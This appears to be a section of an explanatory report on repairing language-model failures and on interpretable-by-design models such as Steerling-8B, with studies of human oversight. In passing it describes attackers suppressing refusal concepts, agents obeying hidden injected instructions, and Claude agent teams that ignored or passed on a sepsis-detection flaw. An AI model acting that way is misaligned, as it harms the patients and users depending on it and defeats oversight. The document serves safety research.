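| Fix | Stops the original failure? | Stops variants? | Survives later training? | Causes new harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex's software patches (Shen and colleagues) | In 97.2% of tasks | In 81.7% of tasks | Unknown | Only 70.9% of patches passed the checks on normal behaviour |
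| Agents' training methods (Chen and colleagues) | Improved all ten failures, by very different amounts | Usually, if the agents used several benchmarks | Not tested | Probably weaker instruction-following; some rejected methods caused needless refusals |
| Anthropic's latest classifiers (Cunningham and colleagues) | Attacks succeeded 1.4% of the time against a probe alone | One serious breach in about 198,000 new attempts | Separate classifier: yes; probe: unknown | Refused 0.05% of real requests, some perhaps correctly |
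| Retraining GPT-4o on good conversations (Dubiński and colleagues) | Almost entirely on ordinary questions | 0.41% misaligned answers with the coding format | Unknown | No meaningful loss of truthfulness |
| Mixing good conversations with 20% insecure code (Dubiński and colleagues) | Under 0.4% misaligned answers from GPT-4o | 22.3% with the coding format | Unknown | Unknown |

The column on later training is the emptiest, and an experiment could fill it. Researchers would start with two copies of a capable model and patch one of them. They would then give both copies the same further reinforcement learning on unrelated work, as a developer would before a release. If u is the unpatched copy's failure rate and p the patched copy's, the share of the benefit that survives is

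(u after − p after) / (u before − p before)

Suppose a patch cuts a model's failure rate from 20% to 2%. After further training, the rate is 12% in the patched model and 15% in an unpatched copy given the same training. The patch now lowers the rate by 3 percentage points instead of 18, so 17% of its benefit remains. A developer without the unpatched copy would compare 12% with the original 20% and conclude that 44% of the benefit had survived.

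To cover the other tests, a separate team would write the variants and keep them secret from whoever made the patch. Some variants would imitate the training examples, because Dubiński and colleagues found hidden failures with inputs like these. Others would come from records of real use, which a model is less likely to recognise as tests. The team would run enough trials to rule out rare failures and would also measure needless refusals and lost abilities.

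## How interpretable language models are built and what they cost in capability

Developers of a model that is interpretable by design could check whether a fix had changed the part responsible for a failure, instead of judging the fix by behaviour alone. But they first have to build such a model that is good enough to use. The most developed attempt is Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, which has a layer of named concepts just before its output.

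### The concept bottleneck

Steerling builds on the concept bottleneck, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. Suppose a hospital wants to estimate a patient's risk from a chest X-ray. One part of the model looks at the image and estimates how strongly it shows each of several named signs, such as fluid in the lungs or an enlarged heart. Another part calculates the risk from those estimates alone:

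image → named signs → risk

If the last step is a weighted sum, a doctor can see how many points each sign added. A doctor who thinks the model has mistaken a shadow for fluid can correct that one estimate and get a new risk immediately. To train the model, developers need images labelled with both the signs and the patient's outcome. Training reduces the model's errors in predicting both.

A strict bottleneck loses any useful information that its list of concepts doesn't cover, and Gao and colleagues report that such models often lose accuracy as a result. Later designs therefore add a side channel for the missing information. This recovers some of the accuracy, but people can then read only part of what determines the answer.

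A language model needs a side channel even more than the hospital's model does, because it has to predict anything people might write. It also needs a very long list of concepts and a huge amount of text labelled with those concepts.

### Labelling the training text

Guide Labs used other AI models to make the labels. Madsen and colleagues split 6.6 million documents, including web pages, scientific papers and computer code, into 44 million short passages. A language model gave each passage about 10 to 15 tags for features such as subject, purpose and tone. This produced about 14 million different tags, many of which meant nearly the same thing.

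A program then sorted the tags into 80,000 clusters with similar meanings. The team discarded about 17,000 clusters whose tags didn't belong together. A language model named the rest, and the team merged near-duplicates. Of the 33,732 final labels, about 33,600 describe content, 80 describe tone, 38 cover references to demographic groups and 8 relate to alignment.

A smaller model learned to assign these labels and applied them to the whole training collection, which contains 1.5 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in 11 billion passages. This step took about 2% as much computing as training Steerling, based on the common estimate of two operations per parameter per token.

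The labels are rough. An AI judge rated their relevance at 2.94 on average on a scale from 1 to 5, and Guide Labs counted a score of 2 as a success. The team also showed nine people lists of words that were unusually common in passages with a given label, without showing them the label. In 55% of responses they saw a recognisable concept, and in 17% they found the words incoherent or noisy.

Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts. The AI-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 or less for the names of similar but wrong concepts. The AI was good at naming concepts, at least in this sample of one in a thousand. The study tested how well the names fit the text, so it couldn't show whether Steerling uses the concepts in the sense their names suggest.

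### How Steerling scores a word

Steerling is a diffusion language model, which learns to predict tokens hidden at random. To write an answer, it starts with a block of 64 hidden tokens and fills them in, beginning with the one it predicts with the most confidence.

Most of Steerling is an ordinary stack of 32 network layers. For each position in the text, these layers produce a list of 4,096 numbers called the hidden state. An ordinary model would use the hidden state directly to score every possible token. Steerling first splits it into three parts:

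hidden state = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

Each concept has a direction, which is a list of 4,096 numbers, and an activity between 0 and 1 that depends on the text. The model has 33,732 named concepts and 101,196 unnamed ones for patterns the labels don't cover. At any position, the finished model uses only the 32 most active named concepts and the 128 most active unnamed ones.

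The final step is a weighted sum, so the score of a token y splits in the same way:

score(y) = Σ aᵢ(Kᵢ · W_y) + Σ bⱼ(Uⱼ · W_y) + ε · W_y

Here aᵢ is the activity of named concept i and Kᵢ is its direction, while bⱼ and Uⱼ are the activity and direction of unnamed concept j. ε is the remainder, and W_y is the list of weights the model uses to score y. A dot means multiplying matching entries of two lists and adding the results.

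For an invented example, suppose the model is continuing a match report and scores the word "goal":

| Source | Points |
|---|---|
| Named concept "football" | +2.1 |
| An unnamed concept | +0.8 |
| Named concept "formal tone" | −0.4 |
| Remainder | +1.5 |
| Total | 4.0 |

Removing "football" and leaving everything else unchanged lowers the score for "goal" to 1.9. Suppose the word "point" scores 3.0 and "football" contributes nothing to that score. If the model had to choose between "goal" and "point", an engineer could calculate in advance that removing "football" would lower the probability of "goal" from 73% to 25%.

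The calculation doesn't explain why the 32 layers made "football" active. The sum is exact only because Guide Labs defines the remainder as whatever the concepts leave out. An engineer could split an ordinary model's scores just as exactly using random directions, but the result would be useless. Steerling's split is informative only if training makes the concepts match their labels and keeps the remainder small.

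Training therefore has three aims besides predicting hidden tokens. The activity of the named concepts should match the labels, the unnamed concepts should reproduce what the named ones miss, and the two groups should not carry the same information. Training also randomly drops some of the remainder so that the model doesn't rely on it too much.

The labels apply to whole passages, so the model has to learn which words express a concept. If a concept's activity at three hidden tokens is 0.5, 0.2 and 0, the model estimates a probability of 1 − (0.5 × 0.8 × 1), or 0.6, that the passage contains it. Training compares that estimate with the label.

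Three quarters of Steerling's concepts are unnamed. The model learns them by reconstructing part of the hidden state, so they resemble the features found by a sparse autoencoder, a post-hoc tool that Guide Labs criticises.

Before instruction training, concepts accounted for 87.6% of the output by Guide Labs' measure, which compares the sizes of the named concepts, the unnamed concepts and the remainder. In the "goal" example, these total 1.7, 0.8 and 1.5, so the measure gives 2.5/4.0, or 62.5%, while the named concepts alone account for 42.5%. The published 87.6% also combines named and unnamed concepts, so the share people can read by name is smaller, perhaps much smaller.

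### The five conditions in practice

Guide Labs designed Steerling to meet its five conditions for inherent interpretability.

| Condition | How Steerling tries to meet it | How far it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| The readable quantities help to produce the output | Each concept adds to or subtracts from the scores | Yes, in the final step |
| An explanation predicts the effect of a change | An engineer can subtract a concept's points | Exactly, if everything else stays the same |
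| Training prepared the model for that kind of change | Practice with hidden tokens and artificially strengthened concepts | Partly |
| The human descriptions are accurate | Labelled text and named concepts | Uncertain; people rated names for 34 concepts |
| The readable quantities explain a stated share of the output | The remainder is reported separately | 87.6%, including unnamed concepts |

Madsen and colleagues call this "a targeted guarantee for specified attribution queries", not an account of the whole model.

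The condition about training caused problems. If the concepts work as their labels suggest, adding a concept's direction to the hidden state should make the model write about that concept. Guide Labs tested this with 72 random concepts on a late pre-training checkpoint. An AI judge gave each text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how clearly it expressed the concept and one for how well it read. The combined score is their harmonic mean, which is high only if both scores are high.

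| Method | Concept present | Text quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Naming and describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Adding the concept's direction | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Adding the direction after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

At first, roughly a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers pushed them. The model's training had not included such changes. Guide Labs then trained it on about 400 million tokens labelled word by word, as part of a longer round of further training. Steering improved, but its combined score was still no better than the earlier version's with an ordinary prompt.

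Suppressing a concept can also raise the scores of unrelated words. When the researchers subtracted the direction for "academic and commercial publishing", words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" scored higher, because the concept had been lowering their scores. Guide Labs now subtracts only the points that a concept adds to a word's score.

Steerling also uses a method called integrated gradients to show which words of a prompt mattered most. The method gradually moves a word's numbers from those of a hidden token to those of the word itself and adds up the effects on the output. The model trained on hidden tokens and on real words but not on mixtures of the two, although Madsen and colleagues say that training prepared it for every state along this path. Hiding a word completely and rerunning the model would be a safer test, though it takes an extra run for every word.

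### Concept leakage

Concept leakage occurs when a concept carries information that its label doesn't mention, such as a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. If removing that concept lowers the model's score for "he", an engineer may wrongly conclude that the model produced "he" because of sport.

Ordinary training encourages leakage, because a concept that carries extra information can help the model predict text. To limit this, Guide Labs began training by feeding the correct labels into the final step in place of the model's own estimates. The labels contain no extra information, so the named concepts couldn't pass any on. Guide Labs gradually used the labels less often and eventually stopped using them, because a model in use has no correct labels.

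A smaller experiment showed that the timing matters. An AI judge rated, out of 5, how well each concept's favoured words matched its name. The rating stalled at about 2.6 when the researchers phased out the labels completely during pre-training, but rose to about 3.7 when they kept using the labels half the time. The two models predicted text equally well, so this difference did not show up in the capability tests.

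None of Guide Labs' four readability measures tests for leakage directly. The judge is given only the words that a concept favours most, so a "sports" concept that also makes "he" slightly more likely could pass. Another measure detects overlap between named and unnamed concepts, but not extra information within a named one. That overlap grew from 1.55 to 2.86 during instruction training.

The error in matching labels is only 0.002, but that is less impressive than it sounds. In the test of the labelling model, passages had about eight labels each out of 33,732. A concept layer that ignored the text and gave every label the same probability, p = 8/33,732, would have an average error of

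−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) ≈ 0.002

so the published figure doesn't show that Steerling detects concepts well.

Researchers could test for leakage by choosing a property the labels leave out, such as whether a passage is about a man or a woman. They would train one classifier to predict that property from the activity of the named concepts and another to predict it from the correct labels. If the first is much more accurate, the concepts probably carry information beyond what they are named for.

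### What the concept layer costs

The concept layer makes up about 4% of Steerling's parameters. Madsen and colleagues expect it to fall below 1% in the largest models if the number of concepts stays the same, but they hope to reach millions of concepts. Each named concept in Steerling needs two lists of 4,096 numbers, so a million of them would take about 8.2 billion parameters, as many as the whole model has now. Guide Labs compressed the unnamed concepts and could probably compress a larger set of named ones too.

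To measure the effect on capability, the researchers trained ordinary and interpretable versions of two kinds of model, diffusion models and the more common kind that writes from left to right. For each computing budget, they looked for the model size with the lowest prediction error, L, and then fitted a curve to the results:

L = a·Cᵅ

where C is the computing used in training. A more negative α means that the error falls faster as computing increases.

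| Kind of model | α, ordinary | α, interpretable | Fall in error with ten times the computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | −0.060 | −0.070 | 13% ordinary, 15% interpretable |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 | 11% ordinary, 15% interpretable |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that interpretability reduces capability by a small, fixed amount regardless of scale. They don't believe the interpretable models would eventually overtake the ordinary ones, although these curves imply it if taken literally. In their smallest models, the concept layer takes up about 89% of the parameters, which makes those models unusually weak and the later improvement look steeper.

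The experiments cover too narrow a range to establish that. Their listed computing budgets run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to about 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50, although the paper describes the range as a factor of 1,000. The budgets for ordinary and interpretable models overlap only between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations. Steerling used 7.6 × 10²², about 250 times the largest of these budgets, and Guide Labs trained no ordinary model of that size for comparison.

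The small models predicted Steerling's error fairly well. The forecast was 2.61, and the actual error was slightly higher at 2.72. Readability improved on all four measures as computing increased. These results show that interpretable models improve predictably, but not how far they are behind ordinary ones.

The loss of capability would also be larger without the remainder. In an experiment with a model of about 1.5 billion parameters, Guide Labs removed the remainder so that the whole output had to come from concepts. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible of four endings, fell from about 36% to 31%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over chance. Guide Labs kept the remainder, so Steerling's small loss of capability depends partly on a component that nobody can interpret.

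### How Steerling compares with other models

Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling with open models of similar size, which they say used 2 to 16 times as much computing. The table gives average scores in per cent.

| Model | Base model, seven benchmarks | After instruction training, six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
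| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | Not included |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The other base models average 57.8, and Steerling scores about 11% lower, close to the gap of roughly 10% that Guide Labs reports. After instruction training, which teaches a model to answer requests, Steerling scores 26% below the others' average of 45.4. This second comparison is more relevant because people mostly use models that have had such training.

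Interpretability may account for only part of either gap. Steerling was trained with less computing power and on little text about mathematics or programming. Guide Labs also mistakenly used a pre-training schedule that hid too many tokens towards the end, and Steerling's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. Further training on 150 billion tokens, with a better schedule and more mathematics and code, raised the score from about 30% to 46%. These problems did not come from the concept layer, but nobody can say how much of either gap it explains without an ordinary model trained in the same way for comparison.

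Steerling is far less capable than frontier models. Its base model's average benchmark score is only slightly higher than that of Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. It solved 8.5% of the short programming exercises in HumanEval, while OpenAI's Codex fully repaired more than half of the flaws in PATCHBENCH, which come from real software projects. Guide Labs pre-trained Steerling for about three weeks on 320 chips, a small fraction of the number developers use for the largest models.

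### Reading more than the final step

Even a perfect concept layer would show only the last stage of Steerling's reasoning. Yang (2026) argues in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* that one readable layer isn't enough to trace a bad output to its cause, and wants several readable checkpoints along the way. In his example, an AI handles a customer's refund request, and the company can inspect and correct the amount before the AI pays it.

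Yang doesn't want every part of the model to be readable, because he thinks that would reduce its capacity too much. A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles, but for exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. Language models use this room to represent far more concepts than they have dimensions. If every direction had to stand for one concept without any overlap, they would lose most of that room.

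The argument doesn't rule out naming directions that overlap. Steerling has 134,928 concepts in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so many of their directions must overlap. It handles the overlap by using at most 160 concepts at a time.

Yang would build his checkpoints from symbols and explicit rules, with neural networks between them. He concedes that most such systems use small networks and handle only narrow tasks. Nobody has a set of symbols that covers everything a language model can discuss. The Cyc project began trying to write one by hand in the 1980s, and Yang says it has paused in recent years.

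### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and his co-authors at OpenAI tried to make the steps inside a language model readable by training models with most of their weights fixed at zero. A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. A weight of zero means two units are not connected. In an ordinary network, each unit connects to so many others that it takes part in many unrelated calculations, which may be why single units are so hard to interpret.

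Developers often remove weak connections after training to reduce computation. OpenAI instead limited a model's connections throughout training, so it had to learn to work with only a few. Researchers can then look for a circuit, the set of units and connections that carries out a particular task.

These circuits can be small because each unit has few incoming connections. As an invented example, suppose each layer has 1,000 units and a researcher traces one unit's inputs back through three layers. If every unit connects to all the units in the layer before, the trace includes about two million connections. If each unit has only five incoming connections, the trace includes at most 155 (5 + 25 + 125), which a person could check in an afternoon. The survey by Gao and colleagues confirms that sparse training produces "compact and interpretable computational circuits".

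Sparse training has greater drawbacks than a concept layer. According to the survey, OpenAI's researchers report a trade-off between capability and interpretability, and their method is difficult to scale. AI chips are also fastest at multiplying large, full blocks of numbers, so the scattered zeros in a sparse model save little work. A sparse model with a million working connections may take almost as much computing as an ordinary one with many more.

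So OpenAI also tried using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. The researchers trained the two together and learned simple mappings between their activations, so that a feature found in the sparse model could help label the ordinary one. People could then keep using the more capable model, but the readable circuits would belong to a different model from the one producing the answers, which brings back Rudin's objection to explaining a black box with an imitation. To test the explanation, researchers would have to change the matching part of the ordinary model and check that its output changed as expected from the sparse one.

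### Other designs

Besides concept bottlenecks and sparse networks, the survey covers three other design families. One uses explicit formulas that people can inspect, as the additive models for pneumonia do. A newer example is the Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which puts a learned curve on each connection. People can plot the curves and sometimes reduce the network to a short equation, but these networks are slow and often perform worse than standard ones as they grow.

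Another family of models represents different kinds of meaning separately. A Backpack language model stores several vectors for each word, roughly one for each sense, and predicts the next word from a weighted sum of them. An engineer can edit one sense of a word without changing the others much. The design may work less well where meanings combine in ways a sum can't express.

The third family divides a model into modules called experts, with a router that selects which ones process each input. Many large models already use experts to reduce computation, but their routers are usually trained to spread the work evenly instead of grouping it by meaning. Some newer designs have hundreds of thousands of tiny experts, in the hope that each will handle a single feature. With so many experts, some may be used too rarely to learn anything.

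In their survey, Gao and colleagues define interpretability broadly enough to include gated units such as SwiGLU, which let the input control how much of a signal passes through. Many ordinary language models already use SwiGLU, and people still can't interpret them. Gao and colleagues also say that researchers have tested most of the designs they cover only at small or moderate scale.

### Does the cost stay fixed?

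Zhang, Zhang and colleagues are less optimistic than Guide Labs. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for finding and changing the parts of a language model responsible for its behaviour, they write that models designed to be interpretable "typically underperform black-box architectures on large-scale, complex tasks". The only source they cite for this is from 2024, before Steerling.

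Zhang and colleagues may still be right. Steerling's scores after instruction training fit their claim, though its smaller computing budget could also explain them. The two views are also compatible, because an interpretable model could underperform at every scale without falling further behind. The evidence so far suggests that the loss in capability depends on how much of the model people want to be able to interpret. Adding a concept layer with an uninterpretable remainder seems to reduce capability only a little. Removing the remainder reduces it a lot, and making the network sparse throughout appears to do the same.

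Even a small fixed gap in prediction error can be costly. On Guide Labs' curve for ordinary left-to-right models, reducing the error by 1% takes about 18% more computing, and reducing it by 3% takes about 66% more. A useful measure of the cost is therefore

m = computing the interpretable model needs / computing an ordinary model needs

for both to reach the same error. If m is 1.2 for small models and still 1.2 for models a thousand times as expensive, the cost is fixed. If it rises to 1.5 and then 2, the cost grows with scale.

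To measure m, a developer would train pairs of models on the same data, with the same architecture apart from the readable parts. Training budgets could run from 10²¹ to 10²⁴ operations, excluding the tiny models that distorted Guide Labs' curves. The two largest models together would take about 26 times as much computing as Steerling did, which is a lot for a small company but probably affordable for a leading developer.

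The developer would also have to keep the readable share constant and count named concepts separately. Otherwise m could stay low because the interpretable model did a growing share of its computation in the remainder or the unnamed concepts, leaving less of it that people could read.

The pairs would also need reinforcement learning, because developers now rely on it to make models better at mathematics, programming and acting as agents. Guide Labs stopped at instruction training, so nobody knows whether Steerling's concepts would keep their meanings through reinforcement learning, or how much capability the model would lose if developers preserved those meanings.

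## Does being able to read a model make it safe?

Being able to read a capable language model prevents harm only if the dangerous part of the model is visible and someone looks at it, recognises the danger and corrects it. Even then, harm can come from parts of the model that nobody can read, or from outside the model.

If v, l, r and c are the chances of success at these four steps, each assuming that the earlier ones succeeded, the share of dangerous faults that reading removes is

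v × l × r × c

If each of the four steps has an 80% chance of success, reading the model removes 41% of the faults. One weak step limits the whole result, so if people recognise only one fault in five, the other four will remain however easy the model is to read.

### Visibility and the time to look

An additive model shows everything it does. Steerling-8B shows less, because of its unexplained remainder and concept leakage.

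Reading a model has an advantage over testing it when the fault is visible. Testers may need millions of trials to trigger a harmful rule that the model rarely follows. If the same rule appeared as a labelled concept, a reader could find it as easily as any other.

Steerling has 33,732 named concepts, though. At a minute each, one person could read all the names in about 14 working weeks, which any developer could afford. But a name alone seldom reveals a danger. The label "asthma" is harmless, but the pneumonia model was dangerous because of how it used asthma. In a language model, the danger may also depend on two concepts being active together. The named concepts form about 569 million pairs, which would take one person roughly 4,700 working years to check at a minute each.

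Reading a single answer is also a lot of work. Steerling uses up to 32 named concepts for each token, so a 500-token answer could involve up to 16,000 concept activities. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that people prefer to see no more than 32 concepts for a whole prediction.

AI could do most of the reading, as Claude did when it reviewed 9.2 million transcripts for Anthropic. An AI reader could pick out the concepts that changed most during training and send the strangest to a person. But if it had the same blind spots as the model it was reading, it could miss that model's mistakes.

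A person who receives a short list may still fail to examine it properly. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) warn that organisations can keep human reviewers in name while giving them too little time, evidence or authority to object. They also describe "calibration debt", which builds up when a system usually works and people start to rely on it too much. The article is a perspective piece with no new measurements, but experiments have tested what people do when they can see inside a model.

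### Noticing a mistake

The largest set of experiments found that transparency could make people worse at catching errors (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*). In these experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a simple pricing model. Everyone saw the same flats and predictions, but some people also saw the model's formula, which used either two or eight facts about each flat.

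The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms a flat had, so it overpriced a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms. In the first experiment, people who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't. Those who saw the two-factor formula predicted the model's output better, but this didn't help them notice that the output was wrong. A second experiment, with prices closer to the US average, gave the same result.

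Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected the formula was distracting people from the odd flat. In a third experiment, people made their own estimates before they saw the model, and the disadvantage disappeared. In the fourth, it reappeared for people who saw no warning about the unusual mix of bedrooms and bathrooms, but not for those who did. A better display can therefore remove the harm, but seeing the formula didn't make people better at catching the error in any of the four experiments.

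However, the researchers had found the flaw by reading the formula, and they used it to design the test. They were looking for weaknesses in the whole model, while the participants were members of the public pricing one flat at a time. A safety engineer's job is closer to the researchers', so these experiments are better evidence about everyday users than about auditors.

Newer experiments have mostly found small benefits or none. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people predicted demand for rental bicycles. Their average error was 108.75 with a transparent model and 115.90 with an opaque one, a difference that could easily be chance. Letting people adjust the model's predictions mattered more. Their average error was 100.0 when they could adjust the predictions freely and 128.3 when they couldn't adjust them at all.

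Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, came closer to an auditor's task. They trained an additive model, the same kind as the pneumonia model, on too little data, so that it learned implausible patterns such as higher demand in strong winds. They then asked 42 people which of six ranges of a factor contained a large error. The participants were right about 33% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. If k is the share of questions to which they knew the answer, and they guessed the rest, then

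k + (1 − k)/6 = 0.33

which makes k about 20%. The participants knew that the model was imperfect and spent an average of 74 minutes on the study. They weren't specialists, though, and the study had no group with an opaque model, so it doesn't show how much the readable curves helped.

Specialists did not clearly benefit either. Furby and colleagues gave 12 clinicians with expertise in dermatology a concept bottleneck model that predicted whether skin lesions were malignant. The model listed the signs it had detected, and the clinicians could correct any of them with a slider, but only seven ever did. When clinicians made no corrections, they agreed with the model 81.8% of the time, although it was right on only 70% of the images in the study. Some of that agreement may be reasonable, since they may have mostly left the model alone when it was right. But the seven who made corrections were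 barely more accurate than the five who didn't (78.6% versus 78.0%).

In a second experiment, 104 people played blackjack with advice from a similar model. Seeing the model's concepts improved their play, but correcting those concepts brought no further significant improvement.

Reviews disagree about how much explanations help. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) compared AI advice with and without explanations and found that explanations added only a small gain. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automatically updated meta-analysis of human-AI collaboration, is more favourable to explanations, finding that people gained more from AI when it gave one.

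The two results could both be right, because explanations help only when they contain something a person doesn't already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments and finds that explanations helped people detect deceptive texts. They helped little when people judged whether a text was positive or negative, because they added almost nothing to what readers could already see.

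Explanations can also mislead people. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 people, who were more likely to accept an AI's decision when it came with an explanation, even if the decision was wrong.

### Correcting what someone has found

Once a doctor had recognised the asthma problem, repairing the additive model was easy. Language models are much harder to correct, as Basu, Patel and colleagues found in *Interpretability without actionability* (March 2026). They tested models on medical triage, which means picking out the patients who need urgent help. Of the 400 cases they used, 144 involved hazards such as severe allergic reactions, overdoses and dangerous drug combinations. A doctor wrote half the cases, and the other half were real messages from patients.

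The study tested three post-hoc methods on Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary opaque model, and a fourth method that changed the named concepts in Steerling-8B, a model built to be interpretable. Without intervention, Qwen detected 65 of the 144 hazards and Steerling detected 51. Yet a probe trained on Qwen's activations could tell hazards from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982. The activations therefore contained almost all the information needed to detect the hazards, and the researchers tried to make the models act on it.

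| Change | Model | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off hazard concepts | Steerling | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Switching off random concepts | Steerling | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Setting 20 hazard features from a sparse autoencoder | Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Steering at layer 22 | Qwen | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Steering at layer 23, twice as strongly | Qwen | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

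The Steerling figures cover only the cases the doctor wrote. The two steering methods are nearly the same, since each adds the average difference between detected and missed hazards to the model's activations.

Changing Steerling's hazard concepts worked no better than changing random ones, so the corrections probably came from disturbing the model in general. Basu and colleagues suggest that the concepts contribute too little to the output, citing the 99.92% of concept activities that were below 0.01. But a figure that high is expected, because Steerling uses at most 32 named concepts at once, which leaves about 99.9% of them with no effect at any given position. Basu and colleagues call the concepts medical, but Guide Labs derived them from general text, so they may also have fit the task poorly.

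Changing the autoencoder features had no effect on Qwen, although 3,695 of them were associated with hazards. Basu and colleagues think later layers made up for the change, because a language model can carry the same information along several routes. An additive model has no such routes, so deleting a term changes its score by a known amount.

The gap between Qwen's activations and its answers is probably smaller than the study suggests. The program that graded the answers looked for particular urgent phrases, and a refined version raised Qwen's detection rate from 45% to 73%. The probe may also have had an easier task than recognising danger. The doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazards but only 68 of the 256 harmless cases. A probe that merely recognised whether a case was a real message would therefore have an AUC of

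(132/144 + 188/256)/2 ≈ 0.83

Even so, the best method corrected only 24% of the misses. Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe to flag cases for a person to review, without trying to change the model's answer, which would make inspection a layer of protection.

Other researchers have made useful corrections without changing a model's activations while it runs. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) collects such cases. One team used internal signs of truthfulness to choose which of a model's own answers to train it on, and the model then made fewer false statements. Another team found that models paid more attention to the relevant documents in a prompt even when they didn't use them in the answer. Reordering the documents improved the results. In both cases, as in the triage study, a model contained useful information that it wasn't using.

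Inspection can also show which training data to remove. A robotics team in the same collection identified demonstrations that were making its robot worse, and got state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data. Changing activations directly sometimes works too. Wang and colleagues reduced emergent misalignment in language models by weakening the "toxic persona" feature.

Orgad and colleagues say these successes are a relatively small fraction of the literature. They cite a benchmark in which prompting and ordinary further training often controlled a language model better than interpretability methods did. A developer who wants only to change a model's behaviour may therefore do better without examining its internals.

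The difficulty remains with a concept bottleneck. In a study by Furby and colleagues, clinicians corrected the signs that the model had detected. The corrections usually made the list of signs more accurate, but only 14 of the 93 changed a diagnosis. The model weighted the signs differently than a clinician would, so correcting one often had little effect on the diagnosis.

### Harm from outside the model

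A model can be fully readable, work exactly as intended and still help someone do harm. A person who asks how a disease spreads may be planning a vaccination campaign or an attack, and the same concepts could be active in the model either way. Preventing misuse therefore also requires information about who is asking and what they do next.

Readability might even help an attacker. Barez and colleagues list malicious exploitation as a risk of mechanistic interpretability. Someone with a copy of a readable model could look up the concepts behind its refusals and try to suppress them.

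Other failures begin in the tools and organisations around a model. The break-ins during Claude's cybersecurity tests happened partly because of a configuration mistake outside any model. Kasneci and Kasneci also discuss agents that obey instructions hidden in documents or web pages. They recommend that the model only propose actions and that separate software decide whether to authorise them. This software would limit the damage however well people understood the model.

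Models that behave well individually can also cause harm when they work together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine agents, one project manager and eight programmers. Every agent in a team ran on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to detect at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

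It could not do both. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, which makes the lowest possible average cost

(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500)/100 = $1,445

The agents had to choose between safety and cost, and teams chose safety less often than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, programs written by teams detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than programs written by a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

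In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. This time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models ranged from 12 to 17. A developer could not have predicted how a model would behave in a team from how it behaved alone or in a different team task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. A single agent usually tested the whole program, noticed that it was missing patients and tried to fix it. Agents in teams did each of these less often and sometimes ignored a problem or left it to another agent. After the researchers controlled for these behaviours, the average gap fell from 24 points to 4 and was no longer statistically significant. The explanation fitted the news task less well.

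Reading the weights could not have revealed the difference, because a model has the same weights whether it works alone or in a team. A reader might even have approved of the cause, which was that agents kept to their assigned tasks. That is usually good behaviour, but it became dangerous here because nobody was assigned to check the whole program. Reading activations during the work might have shown an agent noticing a problem and ignoring it, but the researchers found the same pattern by having another model read the transcripts.

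The most reliable remedy was also a change made outside the model. The project manager wrote a safety document and made one agent responsible for the whole system's safety, with authority to change any file. Group chats and peer review among agents did not reliably help. The study covers only Claude models, so teams built from other models may behave differently.

### Readers still repair faults one at a time

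Someone who finds dangerous patterns by reading a model still has to repair each one. Deleting the asthma term from the pneumonia model, for example, would leave the patterns for chest pain and chronic lung disease in place. An interpretable model therefore still needs patching, but people can look for its faults before anyone gets hurt.

Reading a model can also make the search for faults more systematic, because an engineer who finds the cause of one visible pattern can use it to find others. An engineer who knows only that the model gave a wrong answer has much less information for finding related faults.

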